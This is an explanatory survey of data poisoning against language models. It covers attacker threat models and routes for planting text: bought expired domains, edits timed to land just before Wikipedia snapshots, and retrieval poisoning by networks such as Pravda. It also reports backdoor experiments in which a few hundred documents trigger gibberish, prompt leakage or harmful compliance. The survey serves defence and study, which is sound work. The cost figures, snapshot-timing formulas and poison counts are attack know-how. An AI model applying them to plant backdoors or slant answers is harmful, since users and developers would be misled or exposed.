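# Data poisoning of language models: attacks on training and retrieval, and the defences tested against them

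## What poisoning is and what the attacker is assumed to control

Data poisoning is an attack on a machine-learning system through the data it learns from or looks up. For a large language model, the kind of program behind chatbots and coding assistants, that data is mostly text. Developers train these models on more text than any team could read, much of it copied from public websites, and many assistants also fetch documents while answering a question. Someone who can write even a small part of this text may be able to change the model's behaviour without access to the developer's computers.

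*A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) traces the use of poisoning against deep neural networks to a 2017 experiment on image classifiers. In that experiment, researchers digitally added stickers to stop signs in the training pictures, so the classifier learned to misread signs with stickers. The problem is wider for language models because they take in outside text at several stages, from very different people.

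### From web page to answer

Suppose a web page falsely claims that a certain kettle has won a safety award. A crawler, a program that copies web pages in bulk, copies the page. Other programs strip out the menus and adverts, then drop duplicates and low-quality pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* (2026) follows planted text through each of these steps, because the text can affect a model only if it survives all of them.

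Whatever survives goes into the pretraining corpus. Pretraining is the first and largest training stage, in which the model predicts the next token of a text (a token is a word or a piece of one). The training program adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour, to make the true next token more likely. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, cites an estimate that a model with 520 billion weights may need 11 trillion tokens, so one page about a kettle would be a tiny fraction of the corpus.

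A pretrained model continues text but does not yet behave like an assistant. In the next stage, fine-tuning, developers collect example prompts with good answers and train the model to reproduce the answers. Fine-tuning sets are far smaller than pretraining data. Alpaca, a public set that researchers often use in place of a company's own, has 52,000 examples. The kettle claim enters the fine-tuning set if someone writing an answer about kettles copies it from the page.

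Preference data consists of pairs of answers in which an annotator has marked the better one. Developers use the pairs to train a reward model, a second model that scores answers, and then train the language model to produce answers that score well. If the annotators keep preferring the answer that mentions the award, the reward model will learn to give such answers higher scores. Post-training covers all training after pretraining.

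The claim can also reach the model without any training. In retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), the system fetches documents when a user asks a question, and the model answers from them. *Securing Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Xu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) divides this process into six stages: the outside sources, ingestion and indexing, retrieval, assembly of the prompt, generation, and delivery of the response. During ingestion, the system cuts documents into chunks and turns each chunk into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. The retriever turns the question into a vector too and scores every chunk against it. *Retrieved But Not Reliable* (Tran, Dang and colleagues, 2026) writes the score as σ(E(q), E(Dᵢ)), where q is the question, D₁ to D_N are the documents, E is the encoder and σ is the similarity function. The retriever returns the k documents with the highest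 scores. Since k is usually small, the kettle page has to rank near the top for questions about kettles, but it does not have to outweigh the rest of the web. Some assistants also keep a long-term memory of earlier conversations, which works like a document store that grows with use.

A user may read that the kettle won an award whether the attacker poisoned the pretraining data or the retrieval index, but the two attacks need different repairs. If the page is in the index, an operator can delete it, and the next answer won't draw on it. Pretraining spreads a text's influence across the model's weights, so it can't simply be deleted, and *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* warns that a fix may require retraining from scratch.

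### Poisoning, backdoors and triggers

Poisoning means placing text in a model's training data or retrieval store in order to change the model's behaviour. The intent matters, so an honest mistake in a product review is not poisoning, even if it causes the same errors in the model's output as an attack would.

A backdoor is a behaviour learned from poisoned data that appears only under a condition the attacker chose. The trigger is the word, phrase or other property of the input that activates it. A model acquires a backdoor through ordinary learning, by fitting both the poisoned examples, which pair the trigger with the behaviour the attacker wants, and the far more numerous clean examples, which pair other inputs with normal behaviour. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) used documents in which normal prose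 was followed by a trigger and then gibberish. Their models learned to write gibberish after the trigger and coherent text otherwise.

Fendley and colleagues separate triggers that are fixed insertions from what they call meta-triggers, such as a particular sentence structure or writing style. Searching a dataset for odd character sequences will not find meta-triggers. An attacker can also shift the model's answers on a whole subject without using a trigger.

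### Jailbreaks and prompt injection

Poisoning differs from jailbreaking, in which a user words a prompt so that the model breaks its own safety rules. A jailbreak prompt does not change the model for the next user, whereas a poisoner makes a lasting change, and the victim is usually someone else. An attacker can combine the two by using poisoning to install a backdoor in advance, which can make the model comply with any harmful request that contains the trigger.

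Prompt injection makes a model treat an attacker's content as instructions. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (Hashemi Natanzi and Tang, 2026) calls it indirect when the instructions are in outside material, such as an email, a web page or a code repository, that the application later gives the model. Prompt injection works because a language model receives data and instructions through the same channel. Vassilev and colleagues compare this to the flaw behind SQL injection, in which a database runs text from a web form as a command.

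Prompt injection and retrieval poisoning can overlap in the document store. Tran and colleagues point out that a planted document can offer false evidence, be the passage that a trigger retrieves, or carry an instruction. Text counts as poisoning because of how it got into the store, and as prompt injection because of how it acts on the model. In the kettle example, a page in the index that reports a false award is retrieval poisoning only, since it contains no instruction. A planted page with a hidden order to recommend the kettle is both. An email with the same hidden order, which an assistant opens once and never stores, is prompt injection only. A filter that searches retrieved documents for commands could stop the hidden order but not the false award.

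### Five questions about the attacker

A threat model is a statement of what the attacker wants, knows and can change. Two papers can both report a 90% success rate and describe dangers of very different sizes, because one attacker could edit a single web page and the other could rewrite the training set. For poisoning, the threat model comes down to five questions:

1. Which store can the attacker write to?
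2. How much can they write?
3. What do they know about the model or the retriever?
4. Must they stay hidden, and from whom?
5. What do they want?

Vassilev and colleagues distinguish control of training data from control of the resources a system reads while it runs. An attacker who can only send prompts usually controls neither. Assistant memory is an exception. Xu and colleagues list an attack that plants false memories through ordinary queries alone.

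The amount of poison can be stated as a poisoning rate, which is the share of all examples that are poisoned, or as a poison count, which is their absolute number. The choice makes a large difference to how hard an attack looks. Souly and colleagues planted the same 250 documents, about 420,000 tokens in all, in the training data of models of several sizes. Those documents made up 0.0035% of the tokens for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest, so the rate fell more than twentyfold while the attacker's work stayed the same. Earlier pretraining research assumed an attacker who controls 0.1% of the data. On the largest model's 260 billion tokens, that would mean roughly 155,000 documents of the same length, which would be a lot for one person with a website to plant.

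An attacker's knowledge of the model ranges from white-box access, where they have its weights, to black-box access, where they can at most query it and observe its outputs. Grey-box attackers fall in between. Fendley and colleagues observe that many papers on data poisoning assume the attacker knows the victim's training procedure and so can test the attack in advance. That assumption fits an open model with a published training recipe much better than a commercial one.

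An attacker who wants to stay undetected must evade both the people and programs that inspect the data and those that test the finished model. In *Phantom Transfer* (2026), for example, the attacker poisons a dataset that an AI laboratory uses to fine-tune a model to be concise. The attacker wants the model to favour some target, such as a country, but the model must also learn to be concise as the laboratory intended. The laboratory screens the data before training and audits the model afterwards.

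Attackers mostly want one of four things from a model: broken output, such as gibberish or a refusal to answer; a false answer that the user will believe; compliance with harmful requests that it would normally refuse; or an unauthorised action. Unauthorised actions have become a larger worry now that models send emails and run code. *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026) cites work in which a backdoored tool call sends stored user data to the attacker.

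How precisely the attacker can predict the victim's question also matters. Xu and colleagues distinguish an attacker who wants to flip the answer to one known question from one who wants the answers to a range of future questions to favour a claim, such as "product X is worth buying". They consider the broader aim more realistic but find that most retrieval research tests the narrow one.

The table places four plausible attackers in this scheme. The entries describe typical cases, and a particular company's arrangements could change any of them.

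| | Web publisher | Paid annotator | Dataset uploader | Wiki editor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Store** | Pretraining corpus, if the page survives filtering; any index built from the web | Preference data or fine-tuning examples | Fine-tuning sets of whoever downloads the data | Any index built from the wiki; later pretraining corpora |
| **Amount** | Many pages, but a minute share of the corpus | Their own share of the work | Up to the whole uploaded set | A few passages, until someone reverts them |
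| **Knowledge** | Little about the model or its data mixture | The labelling instructions, rarely the model | Often the likely base model, so they can rehearse | The public articles; perhaps the assistant's answers |
| **Must hide from** | Spam and quality filters | Spot checks and comparison with colleagues | Reviewers, scanners and other users of the set | Other editors |
| **Likely aim** | Broken output, or a favourable claim | Harmful compliance behind a trigger | Harmful compliance, a slanted opinion or an unauthorised action | A false answer on one subject |

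The annotator and the uploader are threats because developers outsource the work of producing data. *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (2026) notes that organisations usually rely on crowdsourcing or open-source contributions for their instruction data and find that data hard to vet. Javier Rando and Florian Tramèr studied the annotator as an attacker in their 2024 experiments on preference data. It is less certain how easily such a person could get into a real company's workforce. Souly and colleagues say that how practical it is to attack fine-tuning data is less well studied than how practical it is to attack through the public web.

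The wiki editor comes close to having what Tran and colleagues call insert-only access, where the attacker can add documents to a corpus but cannot read or delete existing ones. A real editor has somewhat more power, because anyone can read a public wiki and an editor can remove true sentences as well as add false ones. Fendley and colleagues regard poisoning by deletion as understudied in training data too.

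### Success rates and what ordinary tests miss

The basic measure is the attack success rate, the share of test inputs on which the attacker's intended behaviour appears. For a backdoor, the test inputs are prompts that contain the trigger:

attack success rate = triggered prompts that produce the behaviour ÷ all triggered prompts

For a poisoned document store, the test inputs are the questions the attacker targeted. In both cases, the success rate needs to be compared with how often an unpoisoned system gives the same output. If an unpoisoned system already gives the false answer 25% of the time, an attack with a 30% success rate is weak. The success rate against a defence also depends on whether the attacker knew of the defence and designed the attack around it.

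Two more measures show how well the attack hides. Souly and colleagues define them for a backdoor that switches a model from English to German. Clean accuracy is the share of prompts without the trigger on which the model stays in English. Near-trigger accuracy is the same share for prompts containing a string similar but not identical to the trigger. The attacker wants all three measures close to 100%. If similar strings also set off the backdoor, users will stumble on it, and a defender guessing at triggers could find it without guessing the exact string.

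A backdoored model can pass an ordinary evaluation. Suppose a model normally refuses 99% of harmful requests but complies with 98% of those that contain a certain rare string. If the string appears in one request in a million, a test of 10,000 harmful requests has only about a 1% chance of including it, so the developer will almost certainly record about 99%, the same as for a clean model. Even if five of the requests contained the string, the expected refusal rate would fall only to 98.95%, and chance alone moves such a score by about 0.1 percentage points. Adding the string to just 100 requests would reveal the backdoor, because the model would comply with about 98 of them, but the developer does not know the string.

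Souly and colleagues fine-tuned models to comply with harmful requests only after a trigger. Accuracy stayed high on prompts without the trigger and on prompts containing something similar to it, and the poisoned models scored about the same on standard benchmarks as models without the poison. A good benchmark score is therefore very weak evidence that a model has no backdoor.

Another measure, persistence, is the attack success rate after later changes to the model, such as more training on clean data or an attempt at repair. It matters because an attack that fades before the model is released harms nobody.

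### Where the surveys disagree

Surveys differ over what to count as poisoning. The oldest usage confines the word to training. Zhao, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Poisoning in Deep Learning*, define it as the deliberate injection of malicious samples into a training set. They sort attacks along seven dimensions, including the attacker's goal, knowledge and stealth. *Evolving Safety Landscape of Multi-modal Large Language Models* (2026) also assumes an attacker with access to the training set. Fendley and colleagues, who reviewed 65 papers, also keep to attacks on training, but they include model poisoning, in which the attacker tampers with the training procedure and hands over a finished model. That attacker has far more power than any in the table above, so a success rate from one setting is weak evidence about the other. Fendley and colleagues also found that "stealthiness" is used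 inconsistently. Some authors mean that the poison is hard to detect, others that there is little of it.

The surveys also disagree about how to classify attacks that use documents in a retrieval store. Vassilev and colleagues define data poisoning by control of training data, and classify attacks through documents read at runtime as indirect prompt injection. Xu and colleagues call planting a document "knowledge poisoning", and put documents that carry instructions in a separate category. Tran and colleagues go further and describe test-time backdoors, in which no training takes place and the retriever fetches the attacker's document when a trigger appears in the question.

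*Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* instead classifies attacks by the access they require. It argues that an outsider can reach pretraining through the open web, while attacks on later stages require access to some later component of the pipeline. This distinction is useful for fine-tuning and preference data but fits retrieval less well, because anyone with an editing account can change a public wiki that an index copies.

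Hashemi Natanzi and Tang conclude that the word "poisoning" is not specific enough on its own, since the poisoned object might be a pretraining corpus, a document index or an assistant's memory. The disagreement over PoisonedRAG, a well-known attack that plants passages in a document store, supports their conclusion. Xu and Tran each treat it as a central example of poisoning, but it falls outside Fendley's review because the model it attacks has already finished training.

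## How an outsider's text reaches a training set or a document index

Most papers on poisoning assume the poison is already in the training set and measure its effect. Carlini, Jagielski and colleagues (2023), in *Poisoning Web-Scale Training Datasets is Practical*, asked whether an outsider could get it in. Their attacker has little money and no contacts inside the organisations that build the dataset, but knows which web addresses the dataset draws on and can change what a few of them serve. The measurements are now several years old, though later work on pretraining still uses them.

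### Buying an expired domain

Some datasets are only lists of links. The maintainer publishes web addresses, each with a caption or label, and users download the content themselves. LAION-400M, a list of about 400 million captioned pictures, works this way. Users fetch the pictures some time after the maintainer saw them, and may not get the same ones. Carlini and colleagues call an attack that exploits this gap split-view poisoning.

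The easiest way to exploit the gap is to buy an expired domain name. The new owner can serve anything from the old addresses, and anyone who later downloads the dataset will fetch it. The attacker can't change the captions, which are in the published list, but can pick domains whose captions suit the attack.

At 2023 prices, an attacker could spend $60 a year on expired domains and control at least 0.01% of the images in each dataset, or about 40,000 images in LAION-400M. For $1,000, an attacker could control at least 0.05% of LAION-400M or 0.61% of FaceScrub, a 2014 dataset of faces. Older datasets contain more dead links, but new ones have them too. COYO-700M took nearly a year to collect, and on the day it was released in August 2022, 0.1% of its images were already on expired domains that could be bought for under $1,000.

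Carlini and colleagues bought six domains per dataset, served only error messages from them, and counted more than 800 downloads that they could have poisoned. They also tested the attack on a private copy of LAION-400M, replacing 1,000 pictures per target, or 0.00025% of the data. A model trained on that copy gave the target picture the attacker's label in 60% of cases.

A dataset's maintainer can stop the attack by publishing a cryptographic hash with each link. The hash is a short fingerprint that changes if the file changes at all, and the download program discards any file that doesn't match. This also discards harmless images, because websites often resize and re-encode pictures. Of the 3.3 million images in the 2018 dataset CC3M, 2.9 million were still online in 2023, but only 1.1 million matched their original hashes. A looser fingerprint that tolerates resizing would keep more images,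 but attackers can defeat it.

Adoption of hash checks has been partial. Six datasets, including LAION-400M, now publish hashes, and Carlini and colleagues added an optional check to the program that made about three-quarters of the download requests they saw. Three datasets released after the paper first appeared had no hashes. Two older datasets already had them, but most of the scripts people used to download those datasets didn't check the hashes.

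The paper's reviewers objected that the attack works only where standard integrity checks are missing. Carlini and colleagues replied that every large dataset of the past decade lacks them. The attack has a more serious limit for language models, because the datasets it targets link to pictures. Corpora built from Wikipedia or from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, usually contain the text itself, so buying a domain after its pages have been copied doesn't change the corpus. The buyer could still get text into the next crawl, as could anyone else with a website.

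### Editing a wiki just before the snapshot

Wikipedia forbids crawlers on its live site and instead publishes complete snapshots of itself, which dataset builders use. Editors usually undo vandalism within minutes, so a false sentence added at a random time will probably not appear in a snapshot. But an attacker who knows when the snapshot program will reach a page can add the sentence just before, which Carlini and colleagues call frontrunning. The sentence then stays in the snapshot even if editors remove it from the live page.

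English Wikipedia's snapshots began on the 1st and 20th of each month when they studied them. Several programs divided the articles between them and worked through their shares in numerical order, taking nearly a day in all. Wikimedia, the foundation behind Wikipedia, publishes the starting time, and the pace hardly changes from one snapshot to the next. That gives a simple prediction:

tᵢ ≈ t₀ + (tᵢ′ − t₀′)

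Here tᵢ is when the snapshot reaches article i, t₀ is when it starts, and the primes mark the same times for the previous snapshot. The attacker can work out tᵢ′ from the public edit history, because the previous snapshot contains only the edits made before then. Allowing for error in both steps, Carlini and colleagues estimate that an attacker could place an edit within about an hour of the snapshot on average. About 32% of reversions take longer than that.

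An edit fails if it comes too late for the snapshot or so early that someone reverts it first. If the attacker shifts every edit by an amount a from its predicted time, the share that gets through is at least

A(a) = (1/N) × Σᵢ (1 − rᵢ(a)) × (1 − lᵢ(a))

where N is the number of articles, rᵢ(a) is the chance that editors revert the edit before the snapshot, and lᵢ(a) is 1 if the edit comes too late and 0 otherwise. The best choice of a gives 0.065, the source of the widely repeated figure of 6.5% of Wikipedia. Other language editions ranged from 0.95% to 25.3%, with a median of 8.2%, partly because smaller editions have more predictable snapshots.

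Carlini and colleagues estimated the 6.5% from past edits and did not make any malicious edits themselves. They say that limits on editing speed and bans on IP addresses would probably keep a real attacker well below that figure. But they allowed only one attempt per article, and an attacker who cared about a few pages could keep trying.

Carlini and colleagues proposed two repairs. Wikipedia could copy its articles in random order, so that an attacker would have to keep a false edit in place throughout the snapshot to be sure of success. If editors take 2.5 hours on average to catch vandalism and the copying lasts 24 hours, this would protect about 89.5% of articles from a single edit. Alternatively, Wikipedia could hold each copy back for a day and apply the corrections that trusted editors make in that time. Waiting a day instead of five minutes raises the share of bad edits that editors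 catch from 50% to 90%. This second repair delays the release by a day and requires someone to decide which editors to trust. Neither repair gives much protection to pages that few people watch, or against an edit that looks correct to a human reader. Researchers at Wikimedia acknowledged the weakness, but Carlini and colleagues report no change to the snapshots.

### From Wikipedia to a whole corpus

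*Dolma* (2024) describes an open English corpus of three trillion tokens, built to train the OLMo models. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) put Wikipedia at 4.3% of OLMo's pretraining data. Assuming that an attacker could poison 6.5% of Wikipedia, they conclude that up to 0.27% of the pretraining data could be poisoned through Wikipedia alone.

That figure is probably too high. Zhang and colleagues treat 6.5% as a share of Wikipedia's tokens, but Carlini and colleagues estimated a share of its articles, and an attacker who adds a paragraph to an article does not control the rest of it. The 4.3% also seems too high for a corpus of this size, because it would come to 129 billion tokens and English Wikipedia has only a few billion words. Developers often give Wikipedia extra weight in training, but they would have to repeat it many times to reach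 that share. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* puts Wikipedia at 0.067% of the documents in Dolma 3, a later version of the corpus, and 6.5% of that is about 0.004%.

The gap between 0.27% and 0.004% matters a great deal if an attack needs a fixed share of the data. But the experiments of Souly and colleagues suggest that a few hundred documents are enough, which would make the gap much less important, because 6.5% of English Wikipedia is several hundred thousand articles. Developers may also check Wikipedia text less strictly than other text. Zhang and colleagues note that OLMo's developers did not filter it for toxicity.

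Common Crawl is much larger and has no editors to undo bad changes. One way an outsider can add text to it is by commenting on other people's pages. *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda* estimates that public comments across Common Crawl have a 0.15% probability of inclusion, which could affect more documents than Wikipedia contributes to Dolma 3. It finds that text in automatically placed adverts is unlikely to be included. Carlini and colleagues suggest that dataset builders might trust only content that appears on many websites, though an attacker with enough websites could satisfy that rule.

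### Annotators, uploads, feedback and live search

Zhang and colleagues consider post-training data a less practical target than web text, because companies often check and curate it by hand. But Hershkovitz (2026), in *Data Poisoning Primer*, a memorandum for an Israeli security institute, counts annotation work and public model hubs among the plausible routes for an attack. Neither offers a measurement, and outsiders can't easily find out how much of a dishonest contractor's work would pass a company's checks.

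Anyone can upload a dataset or a checkpoint (a saved copy of a model's weights) to a public hub, but persuading someone to use it is harder. A coding agent built on a poisoned checkpoint may inherit its backdoor.

The usual example of poisoning through user feedback is Tay, a Microsoft chatbot that users quickly manipulated into misbehaving in 2016. Hershkovitz treats Tay as a case of poisoning through live interaction. The example applies poorly to a company that collects ratings and trains on them weeks later, because the company has time to filter them first.

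Live search is the quickest route. Schneier's *Poisoning AI Training Data* quotes a technology journalist who spent 20 minutes writing a web page that ranked him first among his colleagues at eating hot dogs. He had invented all of it, including the championship he based the ranking on. Within 24 hours, leading chatbots were repeating it. Despite the article's title, the chatbots almost certainly found the page by searching, since a day is very little time to train and release a new model. The page had no competition because nobody else had written on the subject.

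### Attempts outside the laboratory

Carlini and colleagues looked for signs that anyone had already used the expired-domain attack. They found one suspicious domain in CC3M, owned by a speculator who was serving adverts, and none in LAION-400M. Since then, people have openly tried to get bad text into AI systems.

Poison Fountain, a campaign that began in January 2026, asks website owners to add links that lead AI companies' crawlers to corrupted data. According to SC Media's *Poison Fountain initiative aims to disrupt AI training data*, the organisers were inspired by research showing how little poisoned data an attack needs. Futurism relays a claim that the members work for major US AI companies. Neither outlet reports that the campaign has damaged a model. Because the campaign is public, developers can try to block its links.

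The Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites unconnected to the newspaper of that name, is much larger. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) counts 150 sites, which copy material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin influencers. They published about 3.6 million articles in 2024. Few people seem to read them. The Decoder cites traffic data showing that one site gets fewer than 1,000 visitors a day.

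The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, inferred from the volume and awkward design that the sites were meant for machines, and named the tactic "LLM grooming". Its researchers were more cautious in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists, where *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* calls this the network's "potential intent". Sadeghi and Blachez (2025) provide some support for this reading in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools*, which quotes a Moscow-based propagandist telling Russian officials that pushing Russian narratives could "change worldwide AI". The quote is evidence of an ambition, but it doesn't establish who planned the network or whether the plan worked.

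### Whether the Pravda sites change chatbots' answers

Sadeghi and Blachez of the rating company NewsGuard tested ten chatbots on 15 false stories that the network had spread. The chatbots repeated the false stories 33.55% of the time, debunked them 48.22% of the time and gave no answer the rest of the time (infoDOCKET, 2025).

*LLMs grooming or data voids?*, a peer-reviewed study, disputes both the number and the explanation. In April 2025 its researchers, working from Britain and Switzerland, put 13 questions to four chatbots, repeating each one to allow for chance, and collected 416 answers. Only 21 answers, or 5%, supported a false claim. Pravda sites were cited in 34 answers, but only four of those used them to support the false claim. The study criticises NewsGuard for choosing obscure questions, withholding its full set of prompts and counting some answers as disinformation even though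 they had flagged the claim. NewsGuard did have a separate category for debunked claims, so the last complaint must concern how it sorted borderline answers, which outsiders can't check without a published coding scheme.

The 5% and the 33% come from different questions and partly different chatbots, so they do not directly contradict each other. Of the 34 citations, 14 came from NewsGuard's narrow questions and 20 from questions that the researchers wrote to match obscure Pravda stories. Questions about widely debunked claims produced none. The researchers conclude that chatbots cite these sites because of "data voids", subjects on which reliable sources have published little, and that grooming would have produced citations across all kinds of question.

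The finding is convincing, but the contrast with grooming is less so. Planted pages should do best where they have little competition, as the hot-dog page did, and a network that deliberately fills a data void is poisoning retrieval. The researchers accept that someone may create a void artificially. Their results do count against the stronger claim that the network has shifted chatbots' answers about Russia in general.

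Later audits fit this narrower reading. The Global Disinformation Index's *Russia benefitting from Data Voids to influence LLMs* (2026) deliberately chose subjects with little mainstream coverage. Claude Sonnet 5 repeated contested or false claims from Kremlin-directed or Kremlin-aligned sites in 70% of its 128 answers, and Mistral Large did so in 71% of its 128. Those rates describe the worst case and are a poor guide to what an average user sees. By contrast, chatbots named the Pravda network as a source in only two of 30 queries run by the German broadcaster NDR, according to Centrum.cz's *Miliony zpráv jako potrava pro chatboty. Jak kremelská propaganda infikuje AI*.

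The largest of these audits, *LLM grooming, measured* (Bergmanis-Korāts, Tampere and Fillies, 2026), collected 18,263 answers about Latvia's parliamentary election from four assistants. It covered a wider class of sources than the others, those that hostile states own or influence. Answers in Russian cited such sources 34.6% of the time, compared with 9.8% in English and 4.0% in Latvian. The rates did not rise before the vote, and the researchers mainly blame the way assistants retrieve pages. An answer can cite a source while rejecting its claim, so these are not rates of false answers.

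Estimates of how many people this reaches are rougher still. The American Sunlight Project's *How many LLM users are exposed to Russian propaganda?* estimates that chatbots give 500,000 or more Russian-influenced answers about Ukraine each month in the European Union. It starts by multiplying each country's population by the share of people who get news from chatbots and treating the result as the number of monthly visits, although some people may visit once a month and others fifty times.

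These audits tested systems that can search the web, so none of them isolates what the models learned in training. That would require questioning a model with search turned off and, ideally, comparing it with one trained on the same data without the network's pages. Some developers have acted without that evidence. *TildeOpen LLM* (2026) reports removing the Pravda domains from a model's training data as part of a wider filter for Russian state propaganda, a step its developers believe nobody had taken before.

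## Poisoning the pretraining corpus

To isolate the effect of planted text during pretraining, researchers train some models on a clean corpus and others on the same corpus with poison mixed in. They add the poison themselves, so these experiments don't test whether an attacker could get text into the corpus. Cost also keeps the models small. The largest in this section has 13 billion parameters, far fewer than leading commercial models.

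### Four attacks at a rate of 0.1%

Zhang and colleagues ran the first experiments of this kind in 2024. They trained OLMo models of five sizes, from 604 million to 7 billion weights, on 100 billion tokens from Dolma. Poison inserted at random positions made up 0.1% of the tokens, or 100 million. They then used clean data to turn each model into a chatbot, first by fine-tuning and then by direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains on preference data without a separate reward model.

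Chat models mark the turns of a conversation with a fixed template, which an outside attacker may not know in advance. Zhang and colleagues therefore wrote the poison as conversations in the templates of five models, none of which matched the template their own models would use. They tried four attacks, each on separate models.

The first was denial of service, in which the model writes gibberish after a trigger. They counted a response as gibberish if its perplexity was above 100. Perplexity measures how badly a second model predicts a text:

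perplexity = exp(−(1/n) × Σᵢ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁))

Here n is the number of tokens and p is the probability the second model gives to each token after seeing the ones before it. A perplexity of 100 means a typical token had a probability of about 1%. After post-training, the poisoned models wrote gibberish for up to 100% of triggered prompts. Without the trigger, their responses were no stranger than those of clean models.

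In the second attack, context extraction, the trigger makes the model repeat its prompt, which may contain a company's private instructions. This attack also survived post-training. When triggered, poisoned models with more than a billion weights leaked more of their prompts than clean models did when given a handwritten request designed to extract them. The smallest poisoned model leaked slightly less.

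Belief manipulation, the third attack, has no trigger and affects anyone who asks about the subject. Zhang and colleagues chose 50 pairs of rival products and 50 factual comparisons, such as which of two mountains is taller, and planted conversations that always favoured one side. The post-trained models favoured the attacker's side more often than clean models did, including on questions not in the poisoned data. The test compared the probabilities of two prepared answers, so it didn't measure how often a user would read the false one.

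Jailbreaking was the only attack that did not survive post-training. The poisoned text showed an assistant complying with harmful requests that contained a trigger, but after post-training the poisoned models were not consistently less safe than clean ones. The trigger did often make them incoherent. Zhang and colleagues suggest that their models may have been too weak to write a coherent harmful answer, in which case the result is weak evidence that stronger models would resist the attack.

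They also tested denial of service at lower poisoning rates. A rate of 0.01% worked about as well as 0.1%, and 0.001% still had a clear effect after post-training, but 0.0001% did not.

These models trained on only 5% as much text as the full OLMo run, so they performed worse. The 7-billion-weight model averaged 51% on eight standard benchmarks, compared with 63% for the fully trained version. Every size also trained on the same amount of text, although developers normally give larger models more. If an attack needs a fixed share of the corpus, larger models trained the usual way should be harder to poison, because the attacker must plant more text.

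### 250 documents at every size

In October 2025, Souly and colleagues tested whether the attacker needs more text. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights on about 20 tokens per weight, a ratio that earlier research had found to make the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller models on half and double that amount. They trained each of these eight combinations of model and corpus with 100, 250 and 500 poisoned documents, using three random seeds (a seed fixes chance elements such as the order of the data), for a total of 72 models.

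The backdoor again made the model produce gibberish after a trigger. The attack counted as a success if the trigger raised the perplexity of the model's output by more than 50. With 250 poisoned documents, the increase passed 200 at every model size, but with 100 the attack failed.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them made up 420,000 of the largest corpus's 260 billion tokens, or 0.00016%. If the attack had required the 0.001% that worked for Zhang and colleagues, it would have taken 2.6 million tokens, or about 1,550 documents of this length. Models of different sizes also acquired the backdoor after similar numbers of poisoned documents, even though the larger ones had trained on much more clean text by then.

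Souly and colleagues point out that larger models learn from fewer examples, which may offset the dilution of the poisoned documents by clean text. Another plausible reason is that clean text almost never contains the trigger, so adding more of it does little to weaken the link between the trigger and the gibberish.

It matters which explanation is right, because model size and corpus size mostly grew together in these runs. Only the two smaller model sizes were trained on different amounts of text, and those amounts varied only fourfold, up to 40 tokens per weight. Some developers use far more text per weight. The full OLMo run trains a model with 7 billion weights on about 2 trillion tokens, or nearly 300 tokens per weight. The pretraining experiments don't show whether 250 documents would be enough at that ratio.

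### How the poison arrives and how long it lasts

Training from scratch is expensive, so Souly and colleagues ran further tests on Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion weights and published checkpoints from throughout its training. They resumed training from the halfway point and planted the backdoor that switches the model from English to German.

At each training step, a model processes a batch of examples and updates its weights. Souly and colleagues used batches of 1,024 examples and varied the share of poison in a poisoned batch (10%, 25% or 50%) and how often such a batch appeared (every step, every second step or every fifth step). The attack's success depended mostly on the number of poisoned examples the model had seen, regardless of their share of the data.

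The one exception was that the model needed more poisoned examples when they were packed densely into each batch. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of successive updates to learn a backdoor. Five hundred poisoned examples in one batch contribute to a single update, whereas the same examples spread over 500 batches contribute to 500. If this is right, random shuffling helps the attacker by scattering planted documents throughout training.

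The amount of clean text the model had already been trained on seemed to make no difference. Souly and colleagues took checkpoints from about a quarter, half and almost all of the way through Pythia's training and trained each one on batches made up entirely of poisoned examples. All three reached a high attack success rate after four batches. That is about 4,100 examples, so the figure of 250 doesn't apply to every behaviour and delivery method.

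Clean training after the poisoning slowly weakened the backdoor. Souly and colleagues continued training for at least 1,700 more steps and found that the speed of decay depended on how the poison had been mixed in, even though the attack's success rate started close to 100% in every version. They compared only three mixtures and drew no general rule. In a separate run, as the backdoor faded, the model quickly became less likely to switch language after a phrase that merely resembled the trigger. An attacker might therefore prefer to poison early in training, because the surviving backdoor would be weaker but harder to discover by accident.

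### The same pattern in fine-tuning

Souly and colleagues also fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open chat model from Meta, to comply with harmful requests after a trigger. They varied the amount of clean data from 1,000 to 100,000 examples, and the number of poisoned examples again mattered far more than their share. They fitted this curve to the results:

attack success rate ≈ 0.86 × n^(−0.86^β)

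where n is the size of the dataset and β is the number of poisoned examples. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples in a dataset of 1,000 and about 20 in a dataset of 100,000. They caution that other equations could fit the same data, so the curve is a description of these runs and shouldn't be used to predict much larger ones.

They repeated the test on GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public fine-tuning service. For the language-switching backdoor, between 50 and 90 poisoned examples raised the success rate above 80%, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. The harmful-compliance backdoor showed the same pattern, though GPT-3.5 Turbo needed more poisoned examples than Llama did.

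The number of poisoned examples needed depends heavily on the learning rate, which sets the size of each update. In the language-switching test, lowering the learning rate to a sixteenth of its highest value raised the number needed from 20 to 90. The order of the data also matters. When all the poisoned examples came at the start of Llama's fine-tuning, training on 100,000 clean examples afterwards brought the attack's success rate close to zero.

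These results do not show that a pretraining backdoor would reach the users of a finished chatbot. The main experiments stopped at the end of pretraining, and Souly and colleagues say they did not assess whether a backdoor would survive realistic post-training.

### From planted text to a command on the user's machine

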